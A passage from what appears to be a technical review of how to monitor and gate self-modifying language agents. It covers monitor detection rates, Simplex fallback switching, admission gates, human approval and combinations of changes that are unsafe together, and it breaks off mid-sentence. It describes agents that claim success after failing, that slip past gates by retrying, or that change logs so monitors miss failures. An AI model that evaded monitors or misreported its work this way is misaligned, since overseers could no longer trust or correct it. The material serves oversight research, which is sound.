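Other faults leave no trace in the events. Bollig gives an example of a system whose faulty and healthy runs look identical to the observer, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another example, every fault eventually produces a visible sign, but the delay has no limit. The outage agent could query the deployment database and ignore the answer, and the events in the table would be the same. The fault might appear only when engineers entered the true cause, which could take an hour or a month.

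A monitor's rules sometimes have to change as well, and restarting it with new rules erases what it has already observed. If someone restarted the monitor between the last two events in the table, it would miss the query and report a violation. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in a network of medical sensors in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*. Their monitor is a small state machine that changes state as events arrive and has an error state. When a requirement changes, their method alters the machine but keeps its progress, so a patient's thermometer does not have to report again because someone has added another sensor. On a prototype, this was over five times faster than installing and restarting a new monitor. A person still decides what the new requirement should be.

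Runtime verification needs clearly defined events, but agents produce a lot of free text. Li and colleagues describe using language models to convert unstructured logs into a structured form. That could help when an agent changes the format of its notes, but the monitor's verdict would depend on whether the model converted the text correctly.

### Detection and false-alarm rates in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measure how often monitors for language agents catch failures and how often they raise false alarms. Dubey's covers 2,823 runs. The learned monitor predicts measurements of each step, such as its text and the tool it uses, from the steps before, and scores how far the prediction misses. A slow drift may never cause a large miss, so the monitor also adds up small ones. In simplified form:

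Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how unusual step t is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total S passes a threshold. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 4, a single step that scores 1.5 adds only 0.5, but nine such steps in a row bring the total to 4.5.

Dubey then wrote checks that need no examples of normal behaviour. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, the checks caught more failures than the learned monitor and raised no false alarms. Dubey had written them after inspecting failures in those runs, so 120 later runs are a fairer test. On the later runs, recalculation caught 54% of failures, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 93%, again with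 no false alarms on 64 healthy runs.

The checks also kept working when moved between the same two model families, a change that had made the learned monitor fail. They caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on 10 healthy runs, but the tools stayed the same. If an agent renames its tools, a list of required calls has to identify each call by the outside service it reaches, as in the deployment example. Both checks also suit tasks with a known procedure and an answer that a program can recalculate. Dubey acknowledges that a plausible but wrong number from a tool can't be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

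Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to predict harm. After each step, their monitor updates its ratings of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It combines these ratings into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers used 285 training runs to estimate how often agents move between levels. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. In research and communication tasks, an agent at mild risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

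| Monitor | Failures or violations caught | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour, Dubey | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculated totals, Dubey | 60% | 0% |
| Recalculated totals and required calls, Dubey | 96% | 0% |
| Language-model judge, Dubey | 55% | 5% |
| Risk prediction, Dhodapkar and Pishori | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language-model judge, Dhodapkar and Pishori | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Alarm at risky tools, Dhodapkar and Pishori | 44.7% | 55.9% |

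The two studies looked for different problems, so their rows can't be compared. The risk prediction result is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from 72 test runs and the researchers' counts for all 357 runs show that violations depended mostly on the type of task. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without examining any steps, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raised false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). That rule could not predict when a violation would occur, whereas the monitor warned 3.7 steps ahead on average. The monitor relies on fixed rules about tools and files for 85% of steps, and these rules would often not cover a self-modifying agent that invents tools. The researchers used the same kind of rules to decide which runs counted as violations, which probably favours their monitor over the judge.

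A language-model judge doesn't need fixed rules, but it missed almost half the problems in both studies. In Dubey's, the judge caught every case of an agent abandoning its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted data, all of which the learned monitor caught. Running both would therefore catch more than either one alone. Judges did even worse with agents that claim success after failing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a 2026 study, a small text classifier found 72% of these cases by flagging a tenth of all runs, though half of its flags were false alarms. The best language-model judge found 13% by flagging the same number of runs.

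False alarms are a common weakness. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. A small change in format can trigger a false alarm. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), one part of a monitor was right in only 24% of its interventions, partly because it mistook list numbers and pieces of dates for figures that needed checking.

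*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes separating false alarms from real ones afterwards, using runs that the monitor confidently accepted as examples of safe behaviour. It warns that these accepted runs may not resemble the safe runs that the monitor wrongly rejected. The difference could be large with a self-modifying agent, because the rejected runs are likely to include those in which the agent used something new.

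### VIGIL

Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a separate program that reads an agent's log, diagnoses problems and proposes repairs. In each pass it reads up to 500 events, usually from the last 24 hours, each with a time, a type, a status and some details. Fixed rules translate every event into a label borrowed from human emotions and an intensity from 0 to 1. A failure might become "frustration" at 0.9, for example. The labels are only a way of scoring events. Older events count for less:

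current intensity = original intensity × 0.5^(hours passed / 12)

In VIGIL, a failure scored 0.9 counts as 0.45 after 12 hours. VIGIL discards most weak signals, merges repeats within five minutes, and sorts the rest into strengths, opportunities and failures. It then writes new text for one marked section of the agent's prompt, but abandons the new prompt if the protected section differs by even one byte. It also proposes changes to the agent's code but does not make them itself.

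The case study used Robin-A, a reminder-setting agent built for the test. In all 12 cases, Robin-A announced success before the reminder service confirmed it, and confirmation took 97 seconds on average. No step produced an error. VIGIL identified the premature announcements and proposed waiting for confirmation. After the changes, none of the 12 announcements was premature, and the average delay was 8 seconds.

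This shows that an outside program can find a silent fault in a log and suggest a sensible repair. Cruz reports no comparison with another method, no false-alarm rate and no test on other agents, so the study does not show how often VIGIL would be right. VIGIL also runs only when someone starts it, so it would not interrupt a failure in progress.

During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed because of a programming error. VIGIL reported the cause, suggested two fixes and produced a rougher diagnosis in the meantime. A person then fixed the error and ran the program again, although Cruz presents the episode as self-repair.

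VIGIL's rules depend on the types and statuses of events that the supervised agent writes. If the outage agent edited its logging code and began to record failures as "incomplete", rules written for "failed" would miss them. A record written by a protected program would still show each action, but the rules would have to handle actions by tools that did not exist when the rules were written.

### The Simplex architecture

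Control engineers have a way to use a component they cannot fully check. The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple trusted one, and a rule that switches to the trusted one before recovery becomes impossible.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. The other is fast and too complicated to prove. The combined system works as follows:

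1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any.
2. A timer limits how long it can take.
3. A short check confirms that the result is in order.
4. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The output is always correct, however the fast program works. Sha points out that even a person could take the program's place. The output would still be correct if the program rewrote itself between lists, which is why the idea is attractive for self-modifying agents.

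A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list. But a controller can carry out a doubtful command if the trusted controller will still be able to recover the aircraft afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the well-understood control rules of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle. Some trusted controllers do very little. The one in an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

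### When to switch

The switch has to happen before the system reaches its limit, because some change can occur before the next check. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract from the recoverable range the largest change possible in one control period, and switch when the system leaves the smaller range. For a single quantity, let x be its current value, Δ the largest increase before the next check, and L the limit. The untrusted controller may continue only while:

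x + Δ < L

Suppose the outage agent has a spending limit of $1,000 and can commit at most $50 between checks. At $930, the worst case before the next check is $980, so it may continue. At $950, the worst case is $1,000, so the supervisor stops it. The trusted controller here is a short program that ends the agent and its subagents and sends the alert to an engineer. If running that program might cost $10, the agent has to stop at $940. If the program costs nothing, checking twice as often, with at most $25 committed between checks, would let the agent run until $975.

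The value of x must include money that the agent has committed but the model's provider has not yet billed. The agent must also be unable to commit more than $50 between checks. If the $50 limit is based on 20 subagents that can each commit $2.50 between checks, and the agent rewrites its control loop to start 40, the maximum becomes $100 and the safe stopping point falls to $900. If the supervisor still stopped the agent at $950, the bill could reach $1,050. The supervisor therefore has to enforce the $50 limit itself, for example by refusing further calls to the model once the agent has committed $50 since the last check.

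Switching back needs a wider margin. Suppose an engineer raises the limit to $1,060 after the agent has stopped at $950. The agent could resume, but might have to stop again after two checks. Mehmood and colleagues avoid repeated switching by requiring room for several control periods. If four were required, the agent would resume only if it had more than $200 left.

### Where the analogy with language agents fails

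This method suits spending because stopping is always possible and the supervisor can enforce a limit. Finding the cause of an outage has no comparable fallback. If a simple, trusted program could diagnose any outage, the shop would need the agent much less. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the trusted controller need not do the same work as the capable one, as long as it can keep or restore safety. Handing the alert to an engineer meets that standard, but the shop may lose sales while the engineer starts from the beginning.

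*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need for a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. The system stores a sequence of backup commands and checks at runtime that they would keep it safe. This works for aircraft because a model of their motion can predict where the commands lead, but no equally reliable model exists for what an engineer will do after reading a misleading diagnosis.

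The worst case is just as hard to establish. An aircraft can descend only so far in a tenth of a second, but no formula limits the damage from one sentence by the outage agent, which could lead an engineer to withdraw a sound deployment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of language agents are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the use of Simplex and watchdogs for such agents as an open question.

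Some systems use this separation without claiming the formal safety guarantee of Simplex. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an independent evaluator checks a language model's industrial advice, says explicitly that it does not inherit that guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but any judgement about whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

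Repeated attempts make an uncertain gate weaker. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If an agent submits k bad proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The chance that at least one bad proposal passes the gate is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The agent need not intend to defeat the gate, because trying again after a rejection is ordinary behaviour. Wan and colleagues propose settling the whole set of permitted actions before considering any proposal. If the set contains no bad action, repeated attempts cannot get one approved, even if a different agent takes over halfway through. A spending rule can work this way by permitting any action that costs less than the money left. The method is harder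 to apply to diagnosis, because nobody can write down the set of correct diagnoses in advance.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any gate with incomplete information. Suppose two situations require opposite decisions. Let α be the chance that the gate permits a bad action, β the chance that it fails to permit a useful one, and δ how far its observations differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then:

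α + β + δ ≥ 1

If a diagnosis and its supporting evidence look the same whether or not the deployment caused the fault, δ is 0. A gate that lets through 95% of correct diagnoses must then let through at least 95% of wrong ones. To do better, the supervisor needs evidence that differs between the two cases. It could, for instance, withdraw the deployment in a test copy of the shop and check whether the fault disappears.

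## Which of the agent's changes should be allowed to last?

A supervisor can judge a change to the agent's harness more easily than a single diagnosis, because it can run the agent on the same old incidents with and without the change. Suppose the outage agent blames a full disk for a failure that a bad deployment caused. It then writes itself a rule to check recent deployments before reading any logs. The agent is well placed to write this rule because it has just worked through the failure, but it is a poor judge of whether the rule should stay. The rule will also apply to incidents unrelated to deployments, and the agent wasn't looking at any of those when it wrote the rule.

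An admission gate lets the agent propose changes but uses software the agent can't edit to determine which ones become permanent. Wei and colleagues also treat proposal and admission as separate mechanisms in their general account of self-modifying harnesses. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluator, the logs and the permissions strictly outside the part that changes.

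### Detect, notice and heal

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built a gate of this kind, described in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. It applies to short behavioural rules in plain language, which average 348 characters once in force. The agent can read and write rules, but it cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of why each rule passed. The system works in four stages (detect, notice, heal and validate), and only validation makes a rule permanent.

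To detect trouble, an evaluation service scores the record of each turn from 0 to 1 for task completion and for coherence. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the agent has not finished yet, so the system looks at how each score develops:

- A stall occurs when the best score so far is below 0.5 and ten turns have passed without a gain of at least 0.02 on it.
- A regression occurs when the latest score is more than 0.15 below the best so far.

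If the outage agent's completion score climbs to 0.45 and then stays between 0.40 and 0.46 for ten turns, that is a stall. If the score instead climbs to 0.60, it can stay there without triggering anything, but a fall to 0.44 is a regression.

When either signal appears, the service also scores whether the agent chose the right tools in the latest turn and gave them correct inputs. If either score is below 0.5, the system records a "breach" and saves the session as a test case. Otherwise it records a "trend", which the agent can read about, and saves no test case. In the experiments, about six in ten of these records were breaches. An operator can also supply a direct test of success, such as the true causes that the shop's engineers enter, and the gate uses that test instead of the service's scores whenever it gives a result.

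The system then writes a notice to a workspace outside the conversation. By default the model receives only an index of the rule files and pending notices, and must call a tool to read any of them. The index keeps the standing instructions short even when the agent has written many rules.

The agent itself does the healing by reading the notice, inspecting the turn in question and writing a rule. It waits for the scores after every turn, so a rule it writes in one turn can help in the next.

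A new rule takes effect immediately, on a trial basis, because the gate can only measure a rule that is in force. The gate therefore limits how long a bad rule lasts but doesn't stop it from acting during the trial. A few days with a bad rule might be tolerable for the outage agent, which can only read the shop's services and report to engineers, but an agent that issues refunds could do lasting damage in that time.

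### The replay test

Where possible, the gate validates a rule by replaying saved sessions with the rule in force. It picks up to three sessions in which the same kind of failure occurred and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with good scores that the rule must not worsen. The gate can protect a session's coherence score even if the agent misused a tool, as long as its work was otherwise coherent.

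For each replayed session s and each score j, let Δⱼ(s) be the score with the rule minus the score recorded originally. The gate makes the rule permanent only if both of these conditions hold:

Δ_target(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session

Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session and every measured score

The target is the score that the rule is supposed to improve. In the outage agent's case, the rule about checking deployments might produce these results:

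| Replayed session | Score | Originally | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout failure that the agent blamed on a disk | Task completion (the target) | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Search failure that the agent diagnosed correctly (protected) | Correct choice of tools | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

The target score rose by 0.20, four times what the gate requires. But the protected score fell by 0.08, more than the gate allows, so the gate rejects the change. A larger gain on the target would not have helped, because a gain on one score cannot offset a loss on another. If the protected score had fallen by only 0.04, the rule would have become permanent. The agent could still propose a narrower version of the rule, such as one that applies only when there was a deployment in the hour before the fault.

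This test can accept a harmful rule or reject a harmless one, because an agent rarely behaves the same way twice. The gate's second condition checks at least four scores in each of up to five sessions. Five sessions with four scores each give 20 measurements. If each measurement had a 2% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck alone, and the chances were independent, the gate would reject a harmless rule 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

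Testing against only two protected cases can also miss harmful rules. If a rule harms one incident in ten, two protected cases chosen at random would both miss the harm 0.9² = 81% of the time. The gate does not choose protected cases by their resemblance to the situations the new rule affects, although Tayebati and colleagues name this as an important variant to test.

### The forward trial

Some tasks cannot be replayed cheaply. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the researchers used, testing a single rule would have meant rebuilding the task's whole environment and running it again. For such cases, the gate uses a forward trial, which watches what happens in the next three sessions. Let p₀ be the share of earlier sessions with the failure and p̂ the share during the trial. The rule becomes permanent if:

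p̂ = 0 or p̂ ≤ p₀ − 0.05

If there are no earlier sessions, the system sets p₀ to 1, and a single session without the failure is enough for a rule to pass. A useless rule against a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would therefore usually pass, because the chance that at least one of the next three sessions is free of the failure is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The three sessions also involve different tasks from the earlier ones, which makes the comparison rough. Above all, a forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect harm to anything except the target.

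The outage agent is a good candidate for replay because it only reads. An operator who keeps the logs, measurements and deployment records of past incidents can run the agent on them again without touching the live shop. Replay would be much harder for an agent that restarts services, because the test would need a working copy of the shop.

### How the gate performed

Tayebati and colleagues ran each agent with and without the Self-Healing Harness, on the same tasks in the same order. They used 10 tasks from Terminal-Bench; 168 from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications; and 50 airline and 114 retail conversations from τ²-bench, which tests customer service with tools. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) ran on all four task sets, giving 16 matched pairs. The agents attempted every task four times.

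The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate made 1,244 of them permanent. Replay decided 420 of these promotions and 383 of the 1,062 rejections, so the other 824 promotions, two-thirds of the total, must rest on the weaker forward trial. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, all 70 proposed rules became permanent. Some of the τ²-bench evidence is also weaker than planned, because a limit set in the wrong units cut many of the airline replays short.

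Replay rejected 383 rules. Of these, 172 did not improve the failure that had prompted them. The other 211 (55%) improved it but harmed a protected case, in one instance lowering task completion by 0.60. The true number of harmful proposals could be higher, since each test included at most two protected cases, or lower, since some of the drops may have been noise. Even so, the results indicate that fixing one failure often damages something else.

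A gate that tests only the original failure would have accepted all 211. *GeoSkill* (2026) describes such a gate. Its system keeps an agent's new and revised skills in a working copy, repeats the task that prompted them, and saves the whole set if the task now succeeds. *SkillCommit* (2026) likewise replays only the cases from which a skill came. Both confirm that a change does what the agent intended, which is a stronger test than checking that new code builds, as Exo's default guardian does. But neither checks for side effects on other tasks.

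Agents with the full system also did better at their tasks. Average task scores were higher in all 16 pairs, by between 0.004 and 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose in 12 pairs and stayed the same in 4. But the 95% confidence interval for the gain in task score excluded zero in only two pairs:

| Task set and model | Without the system | With it | 95% interval for the gain |
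|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.006 to 0.040 |
| τ²-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 0.701 | 0.003 to 0.061 |

Among 16 such intervals, about one would exclude zero by chance even if the system had no effect. The agreement between the pairs is better evidence, because all 16 would favour the system only about once in 65,000 experiments if they were independent and the system had no effect. They are not fully independent, because the models shared tasks and each pair ran with a single random seed, and an early rule can alter everything that follows. Even so, the system most likely has a small positive effect.

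The cost of running the tasks rose from $177.06 to $211.46, and writing and testing repairs cost another $92.90, bringing the total to 1.72 times the original. Tayebati and colleagues put the running time at roughly 1.7 to 7 times the original, mainly because the agent waits for its scores after every turn. The individual runs they list took 2 to 8.75 times as long. For the outage agent, the delay could matter more than the money. If a diagnosis that used to take one minute took five, customers would be unable to make payments for another four minutes.

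### Why the gate cannot take credit for the gain

The experiment compared agents that had the whole system with agents that had none of it. The agents with the system received regular scores, notices about their failures, a chance to review what went wrong, and a place to keep rules. Any of these could have raised their results without a gate.

Isolating the gate's effect would require a third group of agents with everything except validation, so that every rule they wrote became permanent immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed this group but did not run it. In their design, this group and the group with validation would both have all their active rules periodically re-tested together, so any difference between the groups would come from testing each rule before keeping it.

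The 211 harmful proposals do not prove that agents would have done worse without the gate. Some of those rules might have done little damage in real use, and the later safeguard might have caught others. Agents without the gate would also have written a different set of rules, because every rule that stays changes what the agent does next, and so which failures it tries to fix. They might even have done better, if the benefit of keeping useful rules sooner outweighed the harm from bad ones.

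The Terminal-Bench runs give some support to the possibility that the notices and rules produced the improvement and the gate added little. The gate rejected nothing in those runs, yet scores rose with all four models, including the largest gain in the study. However, ten tasks are too few to establish much, and none of the four gains is statistically clear.

### Gating skills before they take effect

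Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, did compare gated with ungated changes. Their agent writes skills after each round of tasks and receives the accumulated skills in its instructions in every later round. In the gated version, new skills start in a store that the agent cannot see, and each has to pass several tests:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required format.
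2. The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with the skill and without it, and the skill must not lower the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. The gate tests the surviving skills together, adding one at a time and keeping it only if the combined success rate rises.

The last test exists because two skills can conflict even if each is harmless. The outage agent might have one skill that starts with the service that failed most recently and another that starts with the one most others depend on. Either could work well alone, but an agent with both might waste time switching between them.

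After five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, the gated agent solved 72% with 37 skills, and the ungated agent solved 50% with 179. The ungated agent had reached 62% in the third round before its results declined. When Shang and colleagues turned off one test at a time, the gated agent's score fell by 10 points without the held-out tasks, 8 without the combined test, 4 without the model's review, and 2 (one task) without the format check.

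These results favour gating, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The agent wrote its skills from the same 50 tasks it was scored on, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues rely on the two agents' opposite trends, which they say chance could not produce on 50 tasks. That claim is too strong, because each round builds on the skills from the one before, so the five rounds are not independent trials. On 200 shorter tasks from another benchmark, the gated skills led by only 3.5 points (69.0% against 65.5%).

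They also argue for testing beforehand because cleaning up afterwards helped little. Removing the eight skills they had identified as harmful raised the ungated agent's score only from 50% to 52%. The agent had written later skills while the bad ones were in its instructions, so some of the bad advice survived in the new skills. A provisional rule in the Self-Healing Harness could leave similar traces, since the agent may write other rules while the provisional one is in force. Withholding a skill from the agent until it has passed testing avoids this, but it also delays the use of good skills.

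### Gates that measure safety or look for causes

A gate can only catch the problems it tests for. The scores in the Self-Healing Harness measure how well the agent does its tasks, so a rule that made the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests could pass easily. The strategies that made the coding agent described earlier less likely to refuse malware requests were also useful for ordinary programming.

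Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, put safety into the admission rule itself. Their system, Safety Harness Evolution, revises four parts of an agent's harness: its general instructions, its safety rules, its memory of past safety failures and its limits on tools. After each round, a language model traces unsafe behaviour to the responsible part and proposes an edit. A validity check rejects edits that remove abilities unnecessarily or that appear to raise the score without making the agent safer. The new harness H′ then replaces the best one so far, H, only if:

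S(H′) > S(H) and U(H′) ≥ U(H)

Here S is the safety score and U measures usefulness. The condition on usefulness is needed because an agent that refused every request would be safe but useless. In 20 rounds, the gate accepted five updates, four of them in the first six rounds. One update let the agent recommend apps but stopped it from installing them on a user's phone.

Qu and colleagues tested the updated harness on 185 tasks not used for the updates. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 8.6% with the starting harness, and the agent completed 47.6% of its tasks under attack, up from 33.5%. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged these runs, so some of the improvement may come from edits that happened to match how it judges. Refusals of harmful requests also rose from 78.4% to 86.4% on a second benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4o, which is somewhat reassuring.

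Even when the right score rises, the change may not be the cause. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called HarnessLens. For each proposed change, HarnessLens selects at least five tasks, including some the change should help and some it might harm. It runs each task twice with the old harness and twice with the new one, under matched conditions. A language model compares the runs without seeing what changed. A further review then examines whether the edit explains the differences. If the review finds a real improvement and no harm, HarnessLens tests both harnesses on a second, mostly new set of tasks, where the score must also improve.

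The review of causes strongly affects which changes are accepted. In four runs with one agent, HarnessLens made 19 complete comparisons between an old and a new harness. A rule based only on the score on the first set of tasks would have accepted 10 changes, while HarnessLens accepted 5. In one case the score rose by 50 percentage points, but the review could not trace any newly solved task to the edit. With so few tasks and attempts, luck can easily produce a jump of that size.

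Xu and colleagues also ran a version that accepted changes by score alone. On unseen tasks, the full version solved 2 more out of 40 in one benchmark, 3 more out of 67 in another and 6 more out of 72 in a third. The full version did better in all three, but the differences are small and come from one attempt per task. Across three agents and four benchmarks, HarnessLens improved on the starting harness in seven combinations and matched it in the other five. Two earlier methods that accept changes by their overall score did worse than the starting harness in half of their 24 combinations.

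| Gate | What it tests | Can a change affect real work before it passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | The original failure and up to two protected cases, or three later sessions | Yes |
| Pre-commit gate for skills | Each skill on held-out tasks, then the skills together | No |
| Safety Harness Evolution | Safety and usefulness on a fixed set of 15 tasks, each under six conditions | No |
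| HarnessLens | Tasks chosen for the particular change, then a mostly fresh set | No |

A gate that keeps using the same test tasks gradually becomes less useful, because it may let through a series of changes that happen to suit only those tasks. Wei and colleagues therefore require fresh, independent test data for the admission rule with their strongest statistical guarantee. HarnessLens partly meets this requirement with its second set of tasks, but the gate for skills uses the same 14 held-out tasks in every round.

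Fresh tests take many runs, however. HarnessLens uses 47 task attempts and model sessions to test the first change on five tasks and confirm it. An operator who cannot do this for every edit could use a short replay to check a new note about one harmless timeout and save the long test for a rewritten control loop.

### Human approval

A change can pass every available test and still be a bad idea. Suppose the outage agent proposes a rule not to report faults that clear up within ten minutes. Replays might show fewer wrong diagnoses, because short faults leave little evidence, and no protected score would have to fall. An engineer would see the problem immediately, since a short fault is sometimes the first sign of a long one. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their gate cannot rule out safety violations it does not measure or failures caused by irreversible actions.

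Software that lets people approve an agent's changes already exists. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes AgentClick, a platform on which engineers approve or modify procedures before an agent uses them. *HarnessX* (2026) combines human approval with an automatic gate. The gate rejects any edit that breaks even one task the agent could previously solve, although small losses can still build up unnoticed. An operator can also require a person's approval for edits above a chosen level of risk. The *HarnessX* experiments did not use this approval step, so they give no evidence of how well people perform it.

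Approving every change by hand would be impractical. At five minutes each, the 2,306 rules in Tayebati and colleagues' study would have taken 192 hours to review, nearly five working weeks. After dozens of sensible proposals, a tired engineer might approve the next one without reading it carefully. If only 2% of the changes needed approval, an engineer could spend half an hour on each and finish in 23 hours.

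People are also poor at predicting side effects from the text of a change. For this reason, the gate in *SkillGLoW* (2026) runs each revised set of skills on real tasks. Shortening a skill can make it apply too widely or lose a condition, and a reader can't tell from the wording which has happened. An engineer reading the outage agent's rule about deployments would probably have approved it, because checking deployments first is good advice for most outages. Only the replay showed that the rule made the agent worse at diagnosing a search failure.

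Approval therefore works best as an addition to testing, for changes whose consequences would be serious or hard to reverse. The supervisor has to decide which changes these are, because if the agent rated the risk of its own proposals, it could misjudge a dangerous one and the engineer would never see it. The supervisor can use simple facts, such as whether the change affects when people receive an alert or allows an action that nobody can undo.

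The tests should run before the engineer reviews a change, so that the engineer can see the results and doesn't waste time on changes that fail. The agent must keep working with its old harness until the change is approved, because the Self-Healing Harness allows provisional use, which would let a serious change take effect before anyone had approved it. Approval should cover only the exact version the engineer saw. If the agent later alters even one line, the new version has to go through the tests and the approval again.

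## What goes wrong when approved changes accumulate?

The agent will use each approved change alongside others, including some it has not written yet. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that handles bank accounts. A rule lets everyone in an authorised group use the accounts that the agent has stored. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to its memory adds a new account. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, because he must be in the group and the agent must have the account stored. With both in place he can use it, although nobody decided to give him access.

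Both updates would pass a gate that tested each one against the original harness. A gate that tested the second update with the first already in place could detect the problem, but only if one of its test tasks had Bob ask for the new account. Otherwise the fault would stay hidden until a real request involved both updates.

### Testing updates separately and together

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B. Four existing methods for improving harnesses produced the updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools, and no attacker tampered with them. For each request, the researchers took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran the agent in four configurations:

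| First update | Second update | Result needed for the pair to count |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Safe |
| On | Off | Safe, and the agent still does the task |
| Off | On | Safe, and the agent still does the task |
| On | On | None, because this is the configuration under test |

A pair of updates that met the first three conditions was "eligible". An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates on and the record of its actions showed that the violation arose only from the combination.

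| Benchmark | Cases tried | Eligible cases | Failures with two updates | Failures that needed three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, a simulated bank | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, varied tasks and risks | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few eligible cases |
| Agent Security Bench, ten professional roles | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 |

The last column comes from a stricter test with eight configurations. A violation with all three updates counted only if the other seven configurations, including every pair, were safe. The outage agent could fail this way too if it added an outside contractor to its contact list for the search service, started attaching log lines to its diagnoses, and rewrote its log reader to stop hiding customers' email addresses. Any two of these changes would be harmless. Without the contractor, the addresses would stay inside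 the shop. Without the attachments, the contractor would see only a diagnosis, and with the old log reader, the attached lines would contain no addresses. All three changes together would send customers' addresses to an outsider.

The percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents fail like this, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that. All 600 AgentDojo cases use 60 wordings of a single refund calculation, and every pair includes the same new tool, so the 22 failures may be a few faults repeated many times. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers gave each role a tool with serious consequences, such as one for shutting systems down, and left out tasks that might have justified using it. A deployed agent's failure rate would depend on how many dangerous combinations its own changes create and how often its work triggers them. The study also reports no repeated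 runs of the same configuration, so chance may account for some of the failures. The study does show that updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together, even when nobody intends harm.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Call each version of a note, instruction or tool a state. With three components and n states in each, the number of ways to combine states from at least two components is:

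3n² + n³

The first term counts pairs, with n² for each of the three ways to choose two components, and the second counts triples. Ten states in each component give 1,300 combinations, made up of 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. A new state can combine with one state or none from each of the other two components, so it adds 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 combinations. At five minutes per test, the outage agent's supervisor would need ten hours to test one new note on a single task. With 50 states in each component, there would be 132,500 combinations, and a new state would add 2,600.

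Even this count is too low, because the formula takes at most one state from each component. It omits combinations within a component, such as two notes that contradict each other or two conflicting skills like those that Shang and colleagues' combined test looks for. The 30 states in the first example have more than a billion possible subsets.

### The interaction hypergraph

Zhang and colleagues avoid this work by keeping a map of the combinations that might matter and checking them only when the agent uses them. The map is a hypergraph, in which a single link can join three or more points. Each point, or node, is one version of a state, and each link joins states from at least two components. An ordinary graph joins points only in pairs, so it would not work for the leak of customers' addresses, where no pair of changes is unsafe.

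When the agent changes its harness, the system updates the map and then uses it as follows:

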